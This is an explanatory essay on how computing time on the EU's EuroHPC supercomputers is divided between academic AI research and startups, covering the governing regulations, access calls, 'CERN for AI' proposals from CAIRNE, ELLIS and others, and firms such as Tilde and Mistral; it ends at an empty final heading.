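# Should Europe's public AI computers serve mainly academic research, or also startups and industry?

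## How computing time on Europe's public AI machines is shared out

The European Union and European governments jointly own a network of supercomputers, machines in which thousands of processors work together on one calculation. They built these machines largely for science. Since 2024 the EU has also been opening them to startups that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and Europeans now disagree about who should get priority. Several alliances of researchers want the machines to serve mainly academic work. They also want a publicly funded European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Companies, several national governments and the European Commission (the EU's executive) want computing power that business can use.

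The two camps are competing for a limited amount of processor time. EU rules already divide this time, first between the Union and the countries where the machines are located, and then among different kinds of user.

### Who pays, and what they get for it

The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, buys the machines and sets the terms for using the EU's part of them. According to its June 2025 slides, *AI Factories Access Policy*, the European Commission, 35 participating states and three private members govern it, and total investment in its supercomputers and AI centres is €10 billion for 2021 to 2027.

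The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking currently operates under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), adopted by the Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers sit. The regulation commits up to €3.08 billion from three EU programmes, on condition that the participating states contribute at least as much. The private members, which are associations from the computing and data fields, must contribute at least €900 million.

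The regulation also sets who pays for each machine. For a "high-end" supercomputer, one that can perform at least a billion billion operations a second, the Union covers up to half each of the purchase price and the running costs. For a mid-range machine, it covers up to 35% of each. The host country, where the machine is located, pays the rest, alone or with partner states.

Access time is the computing time that users can get on a machine. The Union's share is directly proportional to what the Union paid, so it cannot exceed 50% of a high-end machine or 35% of a mid-range one. The host country and its partners get the rest and decide among themselves how to divide it. On the Czech supercomputer Karolina, for example, 35% is set aside for EuroHPC applicants, according to *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina* by IT4Innovations, the centre that runs the machine.

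This arrangement limits what an EU-level decision can achieve. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets access rules only for the Union share. Even if it gave all of that share to universities or to startups, national rules would still govern at least half of the computing time on each of these machines.

### What the 2021 regulation allowed

Businesses were already eligible to use the machines before 2024. Article 16 of the 2021 regulation opened them to public and private users and named three main uses: research and innovation under public funding programmes, public sector applications, and the private innovation work of SMEs "where appropriate". (An SME is a small or medium-sized enterprise, which in EU usage has fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.) The list does not include large companies' ordinary commercial work.

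The price rules in Articles 17 and 18 follow the same pattern. Access is free for public sector users, companies working on projects funded by the EU's research and digital programmes, and SMEs doing private innovation. As a guiding principle, free time is awarded through open calls and peer review, in which outside experts judge each proposal. Users who receive it must practise open science, which means publishing what they learn. SMEs doing private innovation are exempt, so a startup can train a model at public expense and keep the results to itself, while a university group or a large firm in an EU project cannot. The Council of the European Union justified these SMEs' free access by the "particular market failures" that small firms face.

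Other commercial users pay a market price, and Article 18 caps this paid use at 20% of the Union's time on each machine. Where the Union holds half the time, the cap is 10% of the machine's total time. The 2024 amendment, which opened the machines to AI startups, did not change Article 18. The Council amended the regulation again in January 2026, so the 20% figure is certain only up to that date.

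The Council allows EuroHPC to buy an "industrial-grade" supercomputer, built mainly for companies, together with a group of private partners. The Union pays up to 35% of the purchase price and the partners pay the rest. Such machines must meet stricter security and confidentiality requirements than scientists usually have. Progress has been slow. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists two board decisions from November 2026, one cancelling the tender for one such machine, named INNOVATE, and one approving a tender for an industrial-grade supercomputer.

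### The opening to AI startups

In September 2023 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the EU would make its supercomputers available to European AI startups. In November, in *Commission opens access to EU supercomputers to speed up artificial intelligence development*, the Commission promised "ethical and responsible" AI startups access to train their models, and a change to the EuroHPC regulation to make that access last.

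The agreed text of Regulation 2024/1732, which the Council of the European Union (2024) circulated in May 2024, a month before its adoption, added a new class of machine, the AI-optimised supercomputer, designed primarily for training large general-purpose models. The Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running these machines, including support staff and services, and receives up to half of their computing time.

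The same text created the AI Factory, a service centre built around an AI-optimised supercomputer or the AI section of an older one, with a data centre attached and specialists who help users get their programs running. An existing supercomputing centre can apply to become one if its machine is powerful enough to train large models. EuroHPC's board added AI Factories to its work programme on 25 July 2024 (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends Work Programme*, 2024). There are now 19 of them, along with 13 "Antennas", partner centres in countries such as Iceland, Ireland and Serbia that link up with a factory elsewhere (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories*).

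The 2024 text supports both startups' and scientists' claims to computing time. It requires the board to write special access conditions for the AI machines, which must include "dedicated access to startups and small and medium-sized enterprises". There is no equivalent guarantee for scientists, but the board must also take account of the needs of research, and the machines' stated purposes include large-scale AI work on scientific problems as well as the development of general-purpose models. Each factory must run a single help point for startups, SMEs and scientific users. The Council did not specify how many hours "dedicated access" should provide.

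### How users apply

EuroHPC hands out the Union share through access calls, which are published invitations to apply. Since April 2025, SMEs and startups working on AI have had three calls of their own.

The smallest allocation is for newcomers. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, a firm sends in a short application, and EuroHPC checks that the firm is eligible and that the job suits the machine. EuroHPC takes applications in order of arrival instead of ranking them against each other. A firm can start within two working days and use a single machine for one to three months.

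Firms with experience of using supercomputers can ask for more. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU hours for at most three months, with approval within four working days. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI models are trained. The full allocation is equivalent to running about 23 processors continuously for three months, which is useful for adapting an existing model but far too little to train a leading one from scratch.

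Requests for more than 50,000 GPU hours fall under Large Scale, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits to one year. A panel of experts evaluates these proposals after cut-off dates that fall twice a month. Slides from VSC, an Austrian supercomputing centre, gave a target of 2 to 10 days for all three company calls. According to the June 2025 slides, winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for young technology companies, skip the evaluation and have priority. Companies that do not qualify for free time can buy time at a market price, under the pay-per-use rule that the Council of the European Union set in Article 18.

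Academics who use AI apply through a separate call, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. It is open to all scientific users regardless of who funds them, to public bodies, and to companies in EU-funded research projects (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Outside experts judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. Research projects that already have EU funding are not evaluated again and get priority. Successful applicants get six months of computing and can start within a month of the cut-off date.

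The science call had six cut-off dates in 2026, roughly two months apart, so a researcher who has just missed one may wait three months to start computing, while a startup with a small job waits days. Part of the gap comes from peer review, which the two smaller company calls do without, and part comes from the schedule of cut-off dates, which EuroHPC could change.

Four calls that predate the AI Factories are open to users of every kind, whether or not they work on AI. Benchmark access is for testing how well a program runs on a given machine, and Development access is for writing and improving code. Both give fixed amounts of time, and applicants get an answer two weeks after each monthly cut-off. Regular access is for big projects and lasts a year. It has only two cut-offs a year, and the EuroHPC JU slides list a four-month review. Extreme Scale access is for the largest projects, and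 its review takes six months.

In the Regular call, the Access Resource Committee, made up of scientists and engineers, ranks proposals on what EuroHPC JU calls "scientific and technical excellence". EuroHPC recently made the committee more formal. It appointed 91 members in August 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *The Access Resource Committee Bureau holds inaugural meeting* (2026), and gave the committee a role in planning the calls too. The committee's steering group can include experts from industry and the public sector, but its members come mostly from the scientific fields that use the machines.

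Computing time awarded through the calls is free, and users owe little in return. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* lists their general duties at the AI Factories: acknowledging the machine in related publications, contributing to events that spread the results, and submitting a final report. Everyone except SMEs doing private innovation also has the open science duty.

### How much each side can get

According to the June 2025 slides, up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of access time may go to the three company calls ("AI industrial innovation") and up to 25% to AI for science. EuroHPC has since issued a newer access policy, version 2025.12, so these percentages may have changed.

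The 30% limit applies to small firms that do not pay for computing time and is separate from the 20% cap in Article 18, which applies to companies that pay.

Suppose the machines together offer 10 million GPU hours a year, and the Union holds a 50% share of each.

| Where the hours go (hypothetical) | GPU hours | Part of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Host countries and their partners | 5 million | 50% |
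| Company AI calls, at most | 1.5 million | 15% |
| AI for science, at most | 1.25 million | 12.5% |
| All other uses of the Union share, at least | 2.25 million | 22.5% |

The "30% for industry" is therefore 15% of the total computing time, or enough for thirty full-size Fast Lane grants. On machines where the Union holds only 35% of the time, it is 10.5%. The last row covers the older calls, paid commercial use, and projects that the board treats as strategic for the Union and admits under special rules. One of these projects is Destination Earth, a programme to build a digital model of the planet. In October 2026, the board endorsed its selection for computing time in 2027 and 2028.

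The 30% for startups and the 25% for scientists are upper limits, so they don't guarantee either group any time. EuroHPC would still comply with the 30% rule if startups applied for only 400,000 of their possible 1.5 million hours, or if it approved only that many. The percentages therefore don't show how much time companies or researchers have received.

The ceilings apply to particular calls, so each group can obtain more time through other routes. Extreme Scale is open to industry, and IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* describes Regular access as covering commercial as well as scientific projects. A firm in an EU-funded research project can use the science call, where its hours count towards the scientists' 25%. Companies can also apply to a host country for time outside the Union share, on terms that country sets. Academics can use the older calls too, and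 a university group training a language model may well do better under Regular access, which provides a full year of computing, than under the call with AI in its name.

The percentages are also easier to change than the split between the Union and the host countries. The regulation sets that split, and only the Council can amend it. The Governing Board largely decides how the Union's share is divided among users. Under Article 17, the board must monitor how much time each category of user receives and may adjust the amounts. Within the limits of the regulation, it could move hours from startups to scientists, or the other way, without a new law.

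## The case for putting research first: CAIRNE, ELLIS and a CERN for AI

Researchers who want Europe's public AI computing to serve science first have mostly asked governments for a new institution, run by scientists and with its own machines, rather than for a larger share of EuroHPC's computing hours. They call it a "CERN for AI", but disagree about what it should do, who should pay for it and what part companies should play.

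### CAIRNE's argument

The idea's most persistent advocate is CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. It started in 2018 as CLAIRE, the name on its older papers. By late 2023 it had more than 460 member organisations and the support of nine European countries, according to *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a plan it wrote with euRobotics, Europe's robotics association.

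Holger Hoos, CAIRNE's chair, and Morten Irgens, its deputy chair, published the current version of the argument in early February 2026. It draws on a CAIRNE report from December 2025, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

Hoos and Irgens start from Europe's dependence on AI systems developed elsewhere. European scientists laid much of the groundwork for AI, and many of them now work for American companies. Hoos and Irgens call Europe a "technological vassal" of a few US firms, and they regard this dependence as a threat both to the economy and to Europe's ability to make its own decisions.

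They then argue that no single European country can rival the superpowers in AI today, just as none could in physics after 1945. CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023) criticised earlier EU policy for making many modest investments in the mistaken belief that coordination would turn them into something large. Irgens had similarly complained in Science|Business, a news service on research policy, that the EU spreads its research money over thousands of poorly aligned projects while member states compete with each other for dominance in AI.

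The precedent is CERN, founded in 1954 when twelve countries whose best physicists were leaving for the United States pooled their money under a treaty. It grew from a modest research facility into the world's leading particle physics laboratory, and the World Wide Web began there.

The first two steps are easier to accept than the third. If Europe's AI science stayed strong while its industry fell behind, a shortage of science is unlikely to be the main cause. The Web is also an awkward example. It came from CERN, but the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* points out that the EU largely failed to benefit economically from the internet. Hoos and Irgens would blame the failure on a lack of concentrated investment. They argue that scientists go where the investment is, so Europe needs a centre big enough to attract them.

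### The six features

CAIRNE lists six features that it thinks made CERN successful:

1. CERN rests on an international treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. Only public money funds it, and no company, single country or body such as the European Commission controls it.
3. Each member country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.
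4. The treaty commits members to substantial funding, so projects can run for decades.
5. It brings people, money and equipment together in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a limited time and then return to their home institutions, research groups or companies.

The second feature matters most for computing time. A company that helps to pay for a machine will expect hours on it, or a say in who else gets them, and public funding removes that claim. The treaty also matters, because a treaty organisation would be harder to redirect than EuroHPC, whose Governing Board can move hours between scientists and startups without a new law. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that CERN's treaty status gives it more protection from political pressure than even national laboratories have.

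Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke in February 2025 of having launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since described two of its own schemes as akin to one. Hoos and Irgens accuse it of "playing with words". They see the first scheme, the much larger AI gigafactories that industry is to lead, as a series of supercomputers. They describe the second, AI for Science, as largely a bundle of grant calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

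They do not check either scheme against the six features, but both would clearly fail. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, the gigafactories depend on private money, will be spread over as many as seven sites, and had only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion committed when bidding opened. The grant calls have no treaty behind them and create no central laboratory.

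CERN itself has been more supportive of the Commission's plans. In EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), CERN and three other intergovernmental laboratories asked for fair access to AI resources and considered the AI Factories and gigafactories a good model for grouping those resources.

### What CAIRNE's plan would mean for access

Hoos and Irgens propose a centre separate from EuroHPC, where a governing body of scientists and government delegates would set the priorities. Companies would neither fund nor control the centre. Hoos and Irgens set no quota for academics on EuroHPC's machines and do not ask EuroHPC to close its calls to startups.

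Companies could still use it in some ways. Under the sixth feature, some visiting researchers would come from firms. In its 2023 statement, CLAIRE asked for "publicly owned and operated" infrastructure and "pre-competitive" development, meaning work done before companies start competing to sell products. It wanted the resulting technology to be broadly available, including to industry. The political scientist Anna-Lena Rüland, who studied CAIRNE's campaign, writes in *How to lobby for large international science projects* that close links to industry are part of the organisation's vision.

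A company could therefore send a researcher, join a project and build products on the results. Unlike EuroHPC's startup calls, CAIRNE does not offer firms free computing time for their private projects, which would hardly count as pre-competitive.

The new centre would affect the existing machines indirectly. Some academics would move their work there, which would free EuroHPC hours for everyone else. But if governments paid for the centre with money they now spend on EuroHPC, there would be fewer new EuroHPC machines to share. CAIRNE's case is mainly about what Europe should build next, and gives only loose guidance on how to divide the computing time Europe already has.

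### ELLIS: shared machines, scattered researchers

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a separate network of machine-learning researchers, also founded in 2018. It too wants public money for AI research and large public computers, but it has opposed putting the research in one place.

The fullest statement of the case for putting research first is ELLIS's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a roadmap for the large general-purpose models that ChatGPT had just made famous. ELLIS asked for an intergovernmental organisation with strong institutions in all parts of Europe, and for at least one large computing centre able to train the next generation of these models.

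ELLIS considered where to put the computers separately from where their users worked. The processors training a single large model have to exchange data constantly, so at the time they had to be in one place, but their users could be anywhere. ELLIS's example was BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries worked on the project, using the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. ELLIS therefore suggested choosing computing sites for cheap, sustainable power and good cooling, away from existing research institutes if necessary, which would also avoid political disputes.

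It expected companies to benefit, mainly through open-source software and models that anyone can use. It did not ask for a fixed academic share of computing time.

In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for gigafactories. ELLIS (2025) welcomed it as a "long-overdue commitment", although much of the money was to come from companies. But it argued that the computers would not reach their full potential without skilled researchers. It also said that ELLIS could grow into a "CERN or EMBL-like organization" (EMBL is the European Molecular Biology Laboratory). That is a bid to host a European AI institution, but one built on a network of 43 sites in 16 countries. Again ELLIS did not ask for academics to have priority on the machines.

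Some of ELLIS's leading members are open to a more central body. Its president, Bernhard Schölkopf, signed a manifesto for a European AI research centre that the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and the physicist Pierluigi Contucci presented in Bologna. Schölkopf's signature does not commit ELLIS. Tremolada's *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* describes the proposed centre as compact, public and independent, with shared computing open to public and private collaborations. Scientists were still debating Parisi's proposal in September 2026, according to Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

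The two networks have also quarrelled over the name "CERN for AI". Rüland found that the CERN label attracted attention but partly backfired among AI researchers. Critics, including ELLIS members, called it misleading because AI computing does not have to be centralised as a collider does, and because the politics of the 1950s no longer apply. ELLIS also had a practical reason to object, since it was promoting a network modelled on EMBL and the EU had limited money for AI. Rüland finds it ironic that EMBL's founders once promoted their laboratory under a name that echoed CERN's.

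### A version with companies inside

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses the label "CERN for AI" for a different institution. It wants a laboratory that develops trustworthy general-purpose AI, does the basic research for it, and turns the results into working systems. It estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

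Some research would happen in-house. The rest would follow the model of ARPA, the American agency behind the forerunner of the internet, where programme directors pay outside teams in universities and companies to work on ambitious goals. The Centre for Future Generations' first report, *CERN for AI*, placed researchers at one central hub and the computers at one to five other sites. Pataki and Reddel's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* put the hardware at about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. An AI Factory could afford about 5,000 under the investment cap that applied when the think tank wrote its blueprint.

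| | CAIRNE | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on all aspects of AI, to restore Europe's technological independence | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, from basic research to commercial use |
| Funding | Public only; about €100 billion over six years in its 2023 plan | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, governments and companies, plus licensing and rental income |
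| Location | One central hub with a network of research centres | One hub for researchers, with one to five computing sites |
| Companies' role | Send researchers, collaborate and use the results; no funding or control | Help to pay, share some rights to results, license models and rent spare computing time; no overall control |

The laboratory's own research would come first, and it would rent any spare capacity to private users. A firm that paid for a particular research programme could also receive part of the rights to its results, an arrangement that CAIRNE's public-only rule is meant to prevent.

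The think tank wants national political representatives on the governing board to keep the laboratory under public control. It prefers a Joint Undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC uses, to a treaty. EuroHPC began work ten months after it was proposed, whereas treaty organisations usually take years to set up. CAIRNE would accept that delay to gain lasting independence.

### Would one centre drain the others?

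ELLIS predicted in 2023 that a single site would most likely take much of the EU's future AI funding without attracting the best people. Researchers at Europe's strongest existing centres might then move overseas. ELLIS gave no figures, and its own sites would compete for the same money. Still, the worry about funding is reasonable, since a centre on this scale would need a large part of any European AI budget.

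CAIRNE replies that researchers would work at its hub only temporarily. In CLAIRE's *A European Vision for AI*, the hub has no permanent scientific staff, and visiting researchers take what they have learned back home. The 2023 moonshot plan repeats the idea.

This addresses the talent problem better than the money problem, and it creates a new difficulty. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues that a laboratory building the most advanced models needs in-house staff, because large training runs demand concentrated effort and quick revision. A hub whose scientists keep leaving would suit shared research projects but would be a poor place to build successive generations of a large model. Yet the moonshot plan promised European alternatives to ChatGPT and similar systems by 2030.

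### Is particle physics a fair comparison?

AI researchers have to keep up with companies that build bigger computers and sell the results, and a public laboratory would have to compete with those companies for staff and chips. Physicists at CERN have no commercial rivals of this kind.

CLAIRE answered with a different precedent, the human genome, which it regarded as too important to leave to industry alone. In 1990, a publicly funded project led by the United States set out to sequence the genome. Celera Genomics, founded in 1998, then tried to do the same for profit. The public project carried on and made its results available to everyone, including industry.

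The Human Genome Project is a closer parallel to a public AI laboratory than particle physics is, because it competed with a company, Celera. It shows that public science can keep a field open when a private firm enters it. But the project had an eight-year head start on Celera, whereas a European AI laboratory would start well behind the companies. Researchers also had to sequence the human genome only once, and the result remains useful. To keep up, a public AI laboratory would have to pay repeatedly for new models and chips, because models soon fall behind newer ones and the Centre for Future Generations estimates that the chips used to train them last about four years on average.

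The comparison with CERN works better if the laboratory does not try to race the leading companies. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange access to the most advanced systems, so that researchers could compare their safety, biases and robustness. The companies' lead is a reason to have a laboratory that does this. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the version governments are most likely to fund, a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leaders, would probably do little for safety.

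### Can public money reach the necessary scale?

CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for about €100 billion of public money from 2024 to 2029, or €16.7 billion a year. They estimated that this was 12 times CERN's budget and roughly a tenth of the EU's. Governments have not provided the money. Even if they had, the centre would have spent far less than the largest companies. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, and company budgets have risen since.

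In reply, the moonshot plan cited CERN, the European Space Agency and Airbus as examples of Europe doing such things before. Airbus is a weak example for CAIRNE, though, because it is a company that sells aircraft. Its example supports the case for pooling money across borders but not for keeping business out.

ELLIS and the Centre for Future Generations also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively modest resources, as evidence that the richest developer will not necessarily win. The Centre adds that money and computing power still matter, and its plan includes private funding.

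On these figures, governments could pay for a very large research centre, but they would struggle to match the leading companies year after year with public money alone. The public-only rule is therefore much better suited to a laboratory that does open research and tests other people's models than to one that must compete at the frontier.

Others doubt that Europe needs a new body. Hogan (2025) reported in *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* that Kimmo Koski of CSC, Finland's national supercomputing centre, wanted the EU to build on EuroHPC instead of starting again.

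### What RAISE offers researchers

The Commission responded to the scientists with RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. This "virtual institute" has no building or central laboratory and coordinates computing time, data, training and grants across existing institutions. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) gives the pilot's budget as €107 million, of which €75 million goes to research and doctoral networks.

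Separately, the Commission has set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe to secure "dedicated access time" on the gigafactories, with priority for EU-funded research projects. A university group with only national funding would not have that priority. The Commission did not say how many GPU hours the money would buy. Until the gigafactories are running, researchers depend on EuroHPC's existing access calls.

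This is a real commitment to academic access, but it makes scientists customers of industry-led machines, and the money comes out of a research budget. It also leaves most of the capacity with others. In October 2025 the Centre for Future Generations expected member states and businesses to allocate more than 83% of the gigafactories' computing power between them. The think tank accepted that academics need more computing, but warned that more computing alone might do little for European independence. Only 6% of the world's AI companies are in Europe, so firms elsewhere might profit from the research instead.

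University associations welcomed RAISE and asked for more money. Others at its launch in Copenhagen were more critical, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). The investor Nathan Benaich said he had sat through three sessions on RAISE and still had no idea what it was "in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association pointed out that some fields need computing power most, while others need better data or more skilled people. Since most of the calls were due in the 2026–27 work programme, some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029.

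RAISE has since moved closer to industry. In October 2026 Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and four other organisations made the first pledges under a scheme for donating resources to researchers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors can offer computing capacity, AI models, data or training, and the Commission will review the scheme every year. Researchers who need a machine now may find donated time more useful than a promise of gigafactory hours. But CAIRNE's second and fourth features are meant to make such support unnecessary, since a company can choose what to give and for how long.

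CERN and Mistral, a French AI company, also announced that they would build what the Commission described as the largest foundation model in physics. CERN's treaty and public funding have not kept it from working with an AI company, and CAIRNE's plan would leave room for similar partnerships.

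## The case for opening the machines to startups and industry

The argument for business access has three premises: European AI firms lack affordable computing power, public machines can supply it, and the resulting products will benefit the public enough to justify the spending. A government could accept one premise and doubt the others. For example, some firms are short of processors but find supercomputers awkward to use.

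### What Draghi proposed

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the argument in *The future of European competitiveness*, his September 2024 report for the European Commission. He attributed much of America's lead in AI to venture capital and to its giant cloud companies, which supply computing power to firms such as OpenAI. He estimated that AI in the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital in 2023, compared with $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States.

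Europe was stronger in supercomputing. Three EuroHPC machines then ranked among the world's ten fastest, and scientists did most of the computing on them. Draghi wanted the network to serve business as well, without neglecting its public research mission or distorting the market. He asked governments to keep adding capacity for AI training, and to add cloud and storage services so that firms could also adapt existing models and run them for customers. He did not ask scientists to give up any of their hours on the machines.

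To give the public a return, he proposed that public computing centres offer innovative small firms free "computing capital" in exchange for royalties, dividends or equity options, which are rights to buy shares later at an agreed price. The centres would spend the proceeds on maintenance and new capacity. The EU would first have to revise its state aid rules, which limit what governments may give to companies.

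Like CAIRNE, Draghi borrowed CERN's name, but his "CERN-like AI incubator" would coordinate AI projects for particular industries, such as carmaking, energy and drug discovery. Research organisations, AI developers and leading companies in each industry would build specialised models together, partly from data the companies contributed. The incubator would therefore depend on companies, which CAIRNE wants to keep out of the funding and control of its own centre. For academic science, Draghi separately proposed doubling EU support for fundamental research through the European Research Council.

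### Are European firms short of computing power?

Much of the public testimony comes from people with something to gain. In Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’* (2024), Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called computing "prohibitively expensive" for startups. He welcomed the AI Factories but thought their budget was too small for them to work without private investment. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, warned in a Mistral AI policy paper that Europe's reliance on foreign technology could lead to economic decline and surveillance. Both men were lobbying, and neither put a figure on the shortage of computing power.

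Mistral's experience as a buyer is better evidence. In *Mistral Compute*, the company described processors as expensive and scarce. It responded by building its own data centres, and took on its first outside cloud customers in March 2026. Mistral now sells computing time, which EuroHPC gives away, so it may not welcome every expansion of free public computing.

Smaller firms show plenty of interest in free computing. The Large AI Grand Challenge, an EU competition that offered computing time and prize money in 2024, drew 94 proposals for four prizes, according to MultiLingual's *Commission Awards Large AI Grand Challenge Prizes to European AI Startups*. Some of those applicants, though, might have been able to pay for computing time.

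*Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a paper from the think tank Interface, draws on interviews with five Polish startups in healthcare, space and defence, as well as an AI Factory host and four organisations that support the industry. It concludes that the startups had a real need for public computing. But neither of Poland's AI Factories was running yet, so the founders were describing what they expected to use.

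None of these startups was building a leading general-purpose model. *Built for Purpose?* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, identifies Mistral as Europe's only AI laboratory of the kind that generates very heavy demand, and rates other users' needs as low to moderate. The shortage therefore seems to be mostly about price and access for many users with modest needs, and a shared public machine suits them better than it would suit a European equivalent of OpenAI.

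### What firms have built

The best-documented user is Tilde, a Latvian language technology company. As a Grand Challenge winner, it received two million GPU hours on LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde used about 1.5 million GPU hours, thirty times the largest Fast Lane grant, to train a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages.

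Tilde compared its model, TildeOpen, with three open models of similar size. TildeOpen came first on grammar and reading comprehension, and in some smaller languages human evaluators found up to ten times fewer errors in its text than in that of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. On a translated test of general knowledge it scored 59.9%, against 69.3% for the best of the other three. TildeOpen writes well in languages that the large developers serve badly, but it does not lead more generally.

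Tilde (2025) kept a public diary of the work. The main training run began in March 2025 and was complete by mid-July. The first half took longer than planned, partly because of software bugs and waits for processors. Tilde then received another 140,000 GPU hours on LUMI to teach the model to follow instructions, and 1.2 million on JUPITER, the German machine, to adapt it for uses such as searching a company's documents. Public computing time has led to a commercial product here, as Tilde now offers to install the model on customers' own computers.

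Other winners have reported less detail. In *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (2025), André Martins, who works for both the translation company Unbabel and the University of Lisbon, reports that Unbabel also received two million GPU hours and that users had downloaded its open models more than 400,000 times. That total covers several models, and Martins did not tie it to the prize. Lingua Custodia, a French firm now called Dragon LLM, developed a new model design on EuroHPC machines. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* credits it with matching leading models using a third of the computing power, but the Commission helped to fund the project and is hardly neutral.

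EuroHPC added computing time for a runner-up, so a fifth firm, Spain's Multiverse Computing, received 800,000 hours on the MareNostrum 5 machine in Barcelona, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

All these firms won a hard competition and got far more computing time than most startups can expect. The organisers also expected winners to release their models openly for non-commercial use or publish their findings, a condition that would put off a firm whose main asset is a secret model.

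Free computing hours can also be expensive to use. Tech.eu's *A consortium by SiloGen and TurkuNLP develops Europe's largest open-source LLMs* (2023) describes a plan by the Finnish company Silo AI and a University of Turku research group to build a family of open models with about 15 million GPU hours. But Silo told Sifted that training on LUMI had been extremely expensive because the machine doesn't use Nvidia's chips, the industry standard (*EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers*). Tilde later trained its model on LUMI, so firms can overcome this problem, but only if they can afford the engineers.

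### Could the machines support a frontier company?

A French government commission wanted France to have enough computing power by 2026 for five companies to train next-generation models, not just specialised ones. Germany's AI plan named JUPITER as part of an effort to improve access to computing power, especially for startups.

Bas and Acelas (2024), in *Compute for Good*, thought EuroHPC was unlikely to produce a European competitor at the frontier. They wrote for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on catastrophic risks, and gave three reasons. First, the leading companies had much larger machines, and Microsoft was reportedly planning a cluster with 17 times JUPITER's peak performance. Second, EuroHPC had to share its machines among many users, and then reserved at most 20% of the time on its AI-capable machines for its AI call. Third, Europe's strongest AI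 firms already had other suppliers; Mistral, for example, had Microsoft.

Later events have mostly supported them. EuroHPC has raised the limit on its calls for companies to 30% of the Union's share of computing time, but many firms still have to divide that time. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, while xAI's American machine, Colossus, had 200,000 by late 2025. Mistral went on to build its own infrastructure.

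The Commission is trying again. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that a group led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, over 13 times as many as TildeOpen. If the model is competitive, the doubts about scale will look overstated.

Startups have a good claim to the machines even if Bas and Acelas are right, because they wanted EuroHPC to concentrate on users who could not otherwise get computing power, including smaller companies, researchers and auditors.

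### Why some firms would rather rent

In October 2025 the entrepreneur Pieter Levels tried to get a processor through the AI Factories, an attempt he described in *EU AI factories require proposal calls and endless ethical questionnaires* (2025). He had expected to sign up, perhaps pay a discounted rate, and log in, as he would with a commercial cloud company. Instead he had to fit his business to a call for proposals and answer pages of questions on topics like respect for human agency. He suggested, without much enthusiasm, that the EU subsidise rentals from European cloud companies.

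This is one person's account, written before he knew whether he would get the processor. But EuroHPC had opened its quick calls six months earlier, and a decision within days doesn't help a founder who gives up on the form. The Polish startups that Interface interviewed had similar priorities. They liked free computing if it came quickly, involved little paperwork and protected their data and intellectual property. They also wanted to move their work easily between an AI Factory and a commercial cloud.

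Part of the difficulty is that supercomputer users must configure their own software and know how to split a program across many processors, according to *AI Factories: It's time to rethink the Cloud-HPC divide* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU expands support for AI startups with access to supercomputers* reports that EuroHPC's early work with Mistral had already shown that startups needed training and advice as well as machine time.

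Companies also need computers to run their finished products. Training a model eventually ends, but a company has to answer its customers' queries every day for as long as it has customers. EuroHPC's company grants last a year at most before the firm must reapply, and no startup can promise a hospital continuous service on those terms. Draghi's proposal to let firms run models on the public network would address this. Otherwise, firms need a commercial supplier as soon as the product works, which explains the interest in making that switch easy.

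### What interface found at thirteen AI Factories

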